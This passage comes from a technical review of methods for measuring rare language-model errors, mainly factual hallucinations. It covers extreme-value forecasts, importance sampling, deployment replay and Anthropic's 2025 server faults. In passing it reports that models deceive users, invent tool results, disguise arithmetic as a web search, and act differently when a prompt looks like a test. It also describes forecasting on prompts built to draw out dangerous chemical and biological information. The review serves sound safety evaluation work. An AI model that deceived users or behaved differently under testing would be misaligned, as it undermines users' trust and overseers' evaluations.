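A judge of factual accuracy often gives a yes or a no. If the chain's score is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one, the chain accepts every rewrite from one true answer to another, because the score doesn't change. It then moves among true answers as ordinary sampling would. At an error probability of 10⁻⁴, it needs on the order of 10,000 rewrites to reach its first false answer, whatever the value of β. A high β only makes the chain stay among false answers once it reaches one. Dorman and colleagues say that biasing towards a yes-or-no property doesn't work, and recommend a smoother score that rises and falls with that property.

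Splitting has the same problem. In the treaty question, every answer that has reached "They signed it in" has the same chance of continuing with a wrong year, so no grouping can pick out partial answers that are more likely to lead to the error. One token later, the error has either happened or not, and it is too late for copying to help. Splitting worked in the chemist example because the risk rose in steps, from 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1, and each step was visible in the text.

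A chain can follow a rough graded score while a stricter judge decides which of the pooled answers count as false. This saves money because the chains have to score so many answers. In the readability test they scored about 8 million stories, which is easy with a formula but would be expensive with a model that looks up facts.

Several scores could serve for factual errors, though none of these studies tried them:

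- **The number of unsupported claims in a long answer.** This is naturally graded and would suit a search for biographies with many errors. It would do little for an answer with a single wrong date.
- **The probability the model gives to a particular false token.** This can rise before the error appears, but the tester has to know which falsehood to look for and needs access to token probabilities.
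- **A reading of the hidden states that predicts errors.** It could guide splitting early in an answer, as hidden states did for toxic stories. It would fail if the model's state looks the same before a true year as before a false one.

A graded score is useful only if small changes to higher-scoring answers are more likely to produce the error than small changes to lower-scoring ones. The distance between the stated year and the right one can fail this test, because an answer of 1850 is no more likely to become 1848 than the correct answer is. A tester could check the method with little computation on an error that occurs about once in a thousand samples, comparing the estimate with a direct count before trusting the method on rarer errors.

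## Forecasting rare failures across many prompts

The methods in the last two sections estimate an error probability for one prompt, but users send millions of different prompts. Researchers have used tests of at most a thousand prompts to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest prompt among tens of thousands, usually to within a factor of ten. Others have estimated failure rates as low as one in a billion over artificial prompts. This work covers harmful answers, single tokens, school mathematics and runaway text, but almost none of it concerns false facts. Its figures hold only for the kinds of prompt the researchers chose.

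### Combining prompts and answers

Let D(x) be the share of users' prompts that are prompt x, and μ(x) the per-prompt error probability at the deployed decoding setting. The chance that a randomly chosen answer is false is

R = Σ D(x) μ(x), summed over all prompts

If users send n independent prompts and get one answer to each, the expected number of errors is nR, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ. Under strict greedy decoding, R is the share of prompts with a wrong answer.

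In an invented example, users ask three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Share of prompts | Error probability | Expected errors in a million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 89.9% | 0.001% | 9 |
| Obscure facts | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| One confusing topic | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |

R is about 0.031%, and the confusing topic causes 65% of the errors. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 37% chance of including none on that topic. If it includes none, the estimate of R will be about a third of the true value, even if the tester measures every prompt's error probability perfectly. R can also change while the model stays the same. If a news story makes the confusing topic ten times as popular, R rises about sevenfold.

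### Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts

A larger set of prompts will usually contain riskier ones than a small test did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast how much riskier. They first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability p that one sampled answer shows the behaviour of interest. If that behaviour is hallucination, p is the per-prompt error probability. They then convert each p to a score:

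s = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 10⁻⁴ has a score of −2.22, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can't exceed 100%.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. For high scores, this gives nearly a straight line:

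ln(share of prompts that score at least s) = a × s + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring test prompts. The riskiest of n prompts should be at about the level that a share 1/n of prompts reach, so

s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and the forecast probability is p(n) = exp(−exp(−s(n))). Since a is negative, the forecast rises with n. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

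Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ at the one-in-100 level and 10⁻⁴ at the one-in-1,000 level. (Here a is about −5.7 and b about −19.5.) The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold step multiplies it by two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
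| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer, calculated as 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). They use the measured probabilities for most prompts and the fitted line for those above the test's range. In the example, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 prompts is about 12%. Without the extrapolated part it would be about 1%, because over 90% of the expected failures come from prompts above the one-in-1,000 level.

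Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape and support it partly by analogy with models' average loss on text held back from training, which falls in a regular way as training grows. The forecast will be too low if the riskiest prompts are more extreme than this shape allows, and too high if risk levels off at some ceiling.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

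The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights a figure of 86% for forecasts such as those extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the true probabilities were so small that such a miss made little difference to the absolute risk.

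A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated 72% of the time. The extreme-value forecasts underestimated 34% of the time, so they leaned toward overestimating, which is safer. They also improved more with extra test prompts. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 prompts, based on 1,000 prompts, were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

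These extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the longer extrapolation to work because it extends only slightly further on a logarithmic plot, but they did not test it. In a related experiment on choosing between two prompt-writing models, their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

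### A fixed sentence as a stand-in

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence that contained the dangerous information. Multiplying the sentence's token probabilities gives that probability exactly, with no sampling and no judge, even if it is as low as 10⁻³⁰. But an answer that gives the same information in different words doesn't count. Some tests used only the probability of a key word, given the part of the sentence before it. That probability is higher, but it applies only once the model has started to give the answer.

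The same shortcut would work for a known confusion. In the treaty example, the most likely wrong year has a probability of 0.04 after "They signed it in", and a tester could read off that year's probability for 100,000 phrasings of the question. This would miss the other two wrong years and any answer that opens differently.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that came closer to measuring real answers. They sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per question, or 500 where failures were scarce, and counted the answers that contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while assuming that the highest value in the test would stay the highest gave an error factor of about 3. When no test prompt reached 50% but a later one did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

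This is the best evidence that the method works on sampled answers, but it concerns prompts that fail often. A hundred answers can't distinguish an error probability of 10⁻⁴ from zero, and the line needs ten usable values. Small counts can also create a trend where none exists. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have an error probability of 1%. With 100 answers to each, about 18 prompts will show four or more errors by chance, so the ten highest estimates will all be at least 4%. A line through those ten points will forecast even riskier prompts. Sampling fresh answers to the ten prompts would expose the mistake.

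For rarer errors, a tester would need better estimates for each prompt, such as the importance-sampling estimates of Angell and colleagues. Jones and colleagues suggest this too, and propose saving effort by dropping prompts early if they are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest.

### When later prompts differ from the test

The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 later prompts in the example concern a topic that the source of the test prompts didn't cover, and the model fails on these 10% of the time. Those 100 prompts alone would produce ten failures on average, although the forecast gave only a 12% chance of one or more. These failures couldn't have been predicted from the test, whichever line was used.

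Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. That seems sensible when use is stable, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model, and the news constantly changes which facts people ask about.

### Random inputs and a single token

In an earlier line of research, all the randomness comes from the input and none from sampling answers. It began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), in which Wu and Hilton used greedy decoding, so that each input produced exactly one next token, and asked how often random inputs would produce a particular token.

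The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton defined eight artificial input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order and fragments of Python code, and drew each token in an input independently. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model calls, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

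Two of their methods apply importance sampling to inputs. One samples input tokens more often if they tend to raise the target token's score, treating each position separately. The other uses a Markov chain that replaces one input token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations without looking for an input that triggers the target token. The better one records the activations for random inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,000 records, this gives about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be.

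Importance sampling was the most accurate overall. Extrapolation from paired activations came next, and the simplest extrapolation did little better than always guessing the same number. Among the importance-sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately did better on smaller models, and the Markov chain did better on larger ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published this work, remains more interested in extrapolation, because a search for triggering inputs can be hopeless. A model might compute a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. ARC's larger aim is to detect catastrophic behaviour that a model might show only after release, by testing the model on a distribution broad enough to include any input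 it could receive. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic, since a developer could block any single worrying token with a simple filter.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Comparing such methods requires a score that treats relative errors alike at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton used

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is a problem because the search methods often find no triggering input and return zero. Wu and Hilton got around this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice a tester would not have those.

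*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces this with a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = q

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At α = 2, the new loss differs from the old one only by including ε. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high have about the same loss. For any α, a tester who is unsure of the true value minimises the expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about it, which makes the scoring "proper".

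The paper also introduces a form of splitting for activations. It draws samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, keeps those for which the target token comes closest to having the highest score, makes altered copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each cutoff.

On Wu and Hilton's models and distributions, the new method had the lowest loss at α = 1.5 for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for the lowest on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the older method of pairing activations had the lowest loss because it tends to overestimate. A developer looking for possible catastrophes may reasonably prefer the older method, but someone deciding where to spend a limited testing budget would probably want the less biased one.

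Results for the rarest tokens are less certain. A target token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is produced by only about four of 4.3 billion random inputs, so the reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%. The splitting method can also count activations that no real input would produce.

### Models that seem equally reliable

Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the school mathematics problems described earlier, which look more like real questions. They gave every version of the names and numbers equal weight and sampled at each model's recommended settings. They again counted a wrong or tied majority vote as a failure.

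On a problem about fish attached to a larger animal, three models exceeded 99.9% accuracy with 16 votes, but their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 0.061% of versions of the problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.033%, and gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, on 0.025%. An ordinary test of a few hundred questions would show no difference between them.

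The ranking depends on the problem, though. On a problem about placing objects on trays, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had no failures, while gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.16% of versions. The models also weren't nearly perfect on every problem, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 7.2% of versions of one about dice. The 2.4-fold gap comes from a single problem and shouldn't be taken as a general measure of the models' reliability.

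Voting also changes the failure rate. With four votes, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on 0.27% of versions of the fish problem, eight times the rate with 16. Some of that difference comes from ties, but the result suggests that a user who receives a single answer would see a higher error rate than the headline figure.

Kim, Gu and colleagues applied importance sampling to the problems to measure such low rates. They started with equal weights and shifted them towards names and numbers that appeared in failures over ten rounds. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer problems than equal weighting. Most gains were much smaller, and the method gained almost nothing where failures were common or widely spread.

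### Runaway and repetitive answers

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied two failures that waste computing power. One is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The other is extreme repetition, which they score as

1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

where Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the answer that are distinct. They counted a score of 0.99 or more as a failure.

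The RareTrap method builds prompts from random numbers. It draws 200 numbers and maps them into the token embeddings of a second model, called the surrogate. (Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model.) It then picks the nearest token at each of 40 positions. This process precisely defines a distribution over token strings, but that distribution doesn't describe what people type.

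RareTrap finds rare failures by splitting, which works toward them in stages. For OLMo-3-7B, with the model's own embeddings as the surrogate, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers each had at least 479 tokens. The method made small changes to the numbers behind those prompts and kept only the changes that left the answer at or above that length. In the new set, the longest tenth of answers each had at least 992 tokens. After one more round, 38.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated overall share that reach that length is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.39%. This estimate took 2,800 answers.

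The study ran ten open models with greedy decoding and used Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for all of them. Their estimated probability of a runaway answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The study also ran two commercial models with their default sampling. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, nearly always through hidden reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high setting reached that length on 0.034%.

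The estimates depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimate was 54.5% with the model's own embeddings and 0.93% with Qwen3-0.6B's. That gap is too wide to be sampling error. The two figures describe different sets of prompts, so neither is wrong. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how common the failures are in use. The method agreed well with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer failures.

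### From test prompts to users

A behavior that is very rare on artificial prompts can be common among users. In random strings of English words, "Harry" might be the last word once in 100,000 strings, so a model would rarely continue with "Potter", but on a website for fans of the books it might do so often. A behavior can also be common on artificial prompts and rarer among users. Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on every RareTrap prompt tested, but that doesn't show that it does so on every real question.

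Importance weights can sometimes convert one rate into the other. If a tester draws prompts from a distribution T, the rate among users is

R = Σ T(x) × [D(x) / T(x)] × μ(x)

This requires knowing how common each kind of prompt is among users, and T must include everything they might ask. It could work for Kim, Gu and colleagues' juggling problem, where about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible values. Given the overall failure rate of 0.03% to 0.05%, the rate works out to roughly 1% for versions with 2/7 and under 0.01% for the rest. A tester who knew how often students meet 2/7 could calculate the rate for those students. This correction cannot work for a test on random token strings, because it contains almost nothing that users write.

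Drawing prompts from real use avoids the conversion. OpenAI does something close to this when it replays past conversations with a new model, though Eshra and colleagues point out that this approach is less precise for very rare events. A tester could use the methods of the last two sections to estimate μ(x) for each real prompt, then average the results.

Whether this saves work depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. In the example with the confusing topic, estimating R to within a standard error of 10% takes about 324,000 prompts with one answer each. Even if the tester knew every prompt's error probability exactly, it would still take about 42,000 prompts, because so few of them concern the topic that causes most of the errors. Precise estimates for each prompt would save work only if each took fewer than about eight answers, but importance sampling typically uses hundreds.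 If every prompt carried a similar small risk, far fewer prompts would be enough, and measuring each one carefully would be worthwhile.

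## What deployed systems show

Records of real use can show how often a model makes a recognisable kind of mistake, down to about one reply in 200,000. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with newer models and forecast these rates with a median error of a factor of 1.5, but none of its categories covers ordinary factual mistakes. Deployed systems can also make errors that the trained model alone would not, as Anthropic's Claude did during server faults in 2025. Several leading models no longer let testers choose the temperature, so a benchmark run at temperature 0 may measure a system that few people use.

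### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will behave badly after release. The researchers cut off real conversations after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

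The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in versions that reason before answering. Eleven of the study's 20 categories concern harmful content, such as hate or graphic violence. The other nine include deceiving the user and showing awareness of being tested.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. At the median error, a behaviour that occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies would be forecast at 15 or 6.7. The paper's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies against an observed 35.2. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic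 with its web browser tool while presenting this as a search.

Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and a test planned in advance found no overall advantage. But where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when a developer most needs a warning, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. The researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results.

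### Which categories are hallucinations

One category, "fabricated facts", is much narrower than hallucination. The grader counts a reply only if the model presents information as true although its written reasoning indicates that it isn't. A wrong treaty year would not count if the model also treated it as correct in its reasoning. Three other categories are also close to hallucination. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

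| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Information presented as true against the model's own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Conceals uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstated or invented results from a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
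| Claims real-world experiences | First-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in misstated tool outputs, which are a type of faithfulness error. Its forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and GPT-5.2's old rate would have been a better guess. A reply that conceals uncertainty may still be true, so that category doesn't measure how many statements were false.

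None of these figures measures how often ChatGPT gets a fact wrong without any sign of it in the reasoning. That rate could be much higher than 0.3%. Measuring it would take a grader that can check facts on any subject a user might raise.

Comparing the forecast with the outcome also can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it misses half of all fabrications in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can match the outcome perfectly even though both figures are half the true rate.

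### Where the method loses resolution

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs at exactly that rate, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 200,000 replies will contain no examples of it.

The limit for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour is higher, at about one in 35,000. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect a new behaviour if it appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of fewer than ten cases is about 0.5%. The assumption is hard to check because the audit has had only one new behaviour to find (calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1), and found it only in hindsight.

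With a suitable grader, the method can measure an average error rate of 10⁻⁴. But it generates only one new reply per conversation, so the researchers would have to resample the flagged conversations to tell persistent errors from occasional ones.

For much rarer failures, the sample is too small. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Unlike extreme-value forecasts, the method doesn't extrapolate beyond the conversations it samples. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to choose the conversations.

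Most of the largest errors came from the replay itself, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers checked this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again. Because the model and prompts were the same, the rates should have matched those in real use, but in some categories they were far apart. Without this mismatch, the largest forecast error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay's sampling software and the live service's, which they have since fixed.

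### The Claude faults of 2025

A more serious example of the same problem occurred at Anthropic in August and early September 2025, when three server faults intermittently made Claude's answers worse (Anthropic, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

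The other two faults changed which tokens the servers chose. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in reply to an English prompt. At about the same time, a change to the token-selection code exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the k most probable tokens, and it sometimes left out the most probable one.

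In the treaty example, dropping the right year leaves only wrong years, with probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Rescaling raises these to 57%, 29% and 14%, so every answer is false. Greedy decoding also fails, because it picks the most likely wrong year. If this fault occurred once in 10,000 answers, a greedy system would have an error probability of 10⁻⁴, even though greedy decoding from the model's own probabilities would have an error probability of 0.

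These errors are therefore not evidence about the trained model's tail. Training had produced the same probabilities as before, and the servers miscalculated or misused them. Once Anthropic repaired the servers, the errors stopped without any retraining. If a fault affects a share f of answers, the error probability that users face is

P(error) = (1 − f) × μ(model) + f × μ(fault)

where μ(model) is the error probability when everything works and μ(fault) is the error probability when the fault occurs. Suppose μ(model) is 10⁻⁴, the fault affects 1% of answers, and 5% of those answers are false. The total is then about 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the model's own rate. Importance sampling on a healthy copy of the model would correctly estimate 10⁻⁴ and miss most of the errors that users receive.

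Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so one wrong token may not make the final answer wrong. Ordinary accuracy scores are also too noisy to reveal such a rare fault. The fault in the example would lower a score by 0.05 percentage points, while SimpleQA scores can vary by more than ten times that much between runs by chance.

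The incident is strong evidence for testing the system as deployed and for continuing to test it after release. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware: Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. If all of a tester's requests reach machines that work correctly, 30,000 error-free answers put no upper limit on the error rate for people whose requests go to faulty ones. The incident is weaker evidence about hallucinations, because the postmortem's examples of bad output are stray characters and broken code rather than false statements.

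### Sampling settings in current services

Anthropic now gives testers little control over sampling. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. The model always reasons before answering. Testers can choose among five effort levels, which control how deeply it reasons. The default is "high".

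Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash accept custom temperature, top-k and top-p values but ignore them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. The default temperature for Gemini 3 models is 1.0, and lower values may cause looping, according to Google Cloud's prompting guide. The reseller EvoLink reports that Gemini 4 Argon returns an error for out-of-range values, but this doesn't show whether values within the range have any effect.

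OpenAI's reasoning models have similar limits. Microsoft, which also sells access to them, listed temperature, top-p and token probabilities as unsupported in August 2025. But GPT-5.2 allows temperature and top-p when the reasoning effort is "none", its default, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum. The rules for GPT-6 may differ.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | What a tester can change |
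|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Developers should omit both | Effort |
| Older Claude models on Amazon's cloud | Defaults of 1 and 0.999 | Both settings |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | The service ignores custom values | Thinking level |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | The service accepts both | Both settings |

AWS's *Request and Response* lists the defaults for older Claude models, which are close to full sampling. At those defaults, users would get a wrong answer to the treaty question 7% of the time, but a benchmark run at temperature 0 would measure an error probability of 0. The benchmark would be a fair test only for applications that also set the temperature to 0.

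On newer models, a temperature-0 benchmark may not be possible. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many models, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default, and Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.2 is the same. The rejection at least alerts the tester, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the request and samples at its own setting. A published score could therefore be labeled "temperature 0" when no such test took place. If the answers varied between runs, the tester might wrongly blame rounding errors.

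Fixed settings help anyone looking for rare errors, because repeated requests now sample from the same setting that other users of the interface get, and the rule of three gives a bound on the error rate at that setting. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 30,000 answers of 500 tokens each, including the reasoning, would cost about $600. The bound would apply only to one prompt at one effort level. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium" effort, so a tester who doesn't specify the effort level compares the two models at different levels.

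The more efficient methods have become harder for outside testers to use. Markov chains and splitting require the tester to supply the start of an answer. Fable 5.2 rejects requests that do this, and Google tells developers to remove such openings for its recent Flash models. Microsoft lists token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, which rules out importance sampling because it needs those probabilities.

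The same model can give different results in an app and through an API, even at identical sampling settings, because the app adds its own instructions. In one of Anthropic's political tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of answers through the API and 60.2% on claude.ai, where the instructions ask for even-handedness. Safety filters can also affect results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) argues that a score for Claude Fable 5 without its filters describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them may change whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

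### What field data can and can't measure

Real conversations contain questions that a benchmark writer might never think of, along with the earlier turns and the app's instructions. They also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and evaluations, it labelled as evaluations about 5% of the real conversations, about 5% of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of traditional tests. This matters if a model answers more carefully when a question looks like a test.

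Field data can't give a true error rate when users don't notice the errors. Users could see that something was wrong when Claude produced Thai characters, but a wrong treaty year looks like the right one. If one in 100 people who receive the wrong year notices, and one in ten of those reports it, a thousand wrong answers will produce one report on average, with a 37% chance of producing none.

Developers could look for unreported errors in their records, but privacy limits what they can read. Anthropic's controls restrict engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company acknowledges that this slowed its investigation in 2025, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic*, Willison's (2025) blog post on the incident. OpenAI's study excluded business customers, temporary chats, API traffic and everyone who had opted out of data sharing. For technical reasons, it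 also excluded conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence of how faithfully the models summarise uploaded documents.

Rates also drift during deployment, so a rate measured in one fortnight may not hold in the next. Williams and colleagues found that typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between models, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this variation.

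Outside researchers have even less data. As a substitute for private conversations, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts this accurate can reveal a tenfold rise in a behaviour, but a study of factual errors would still need a grader that can recognise them.
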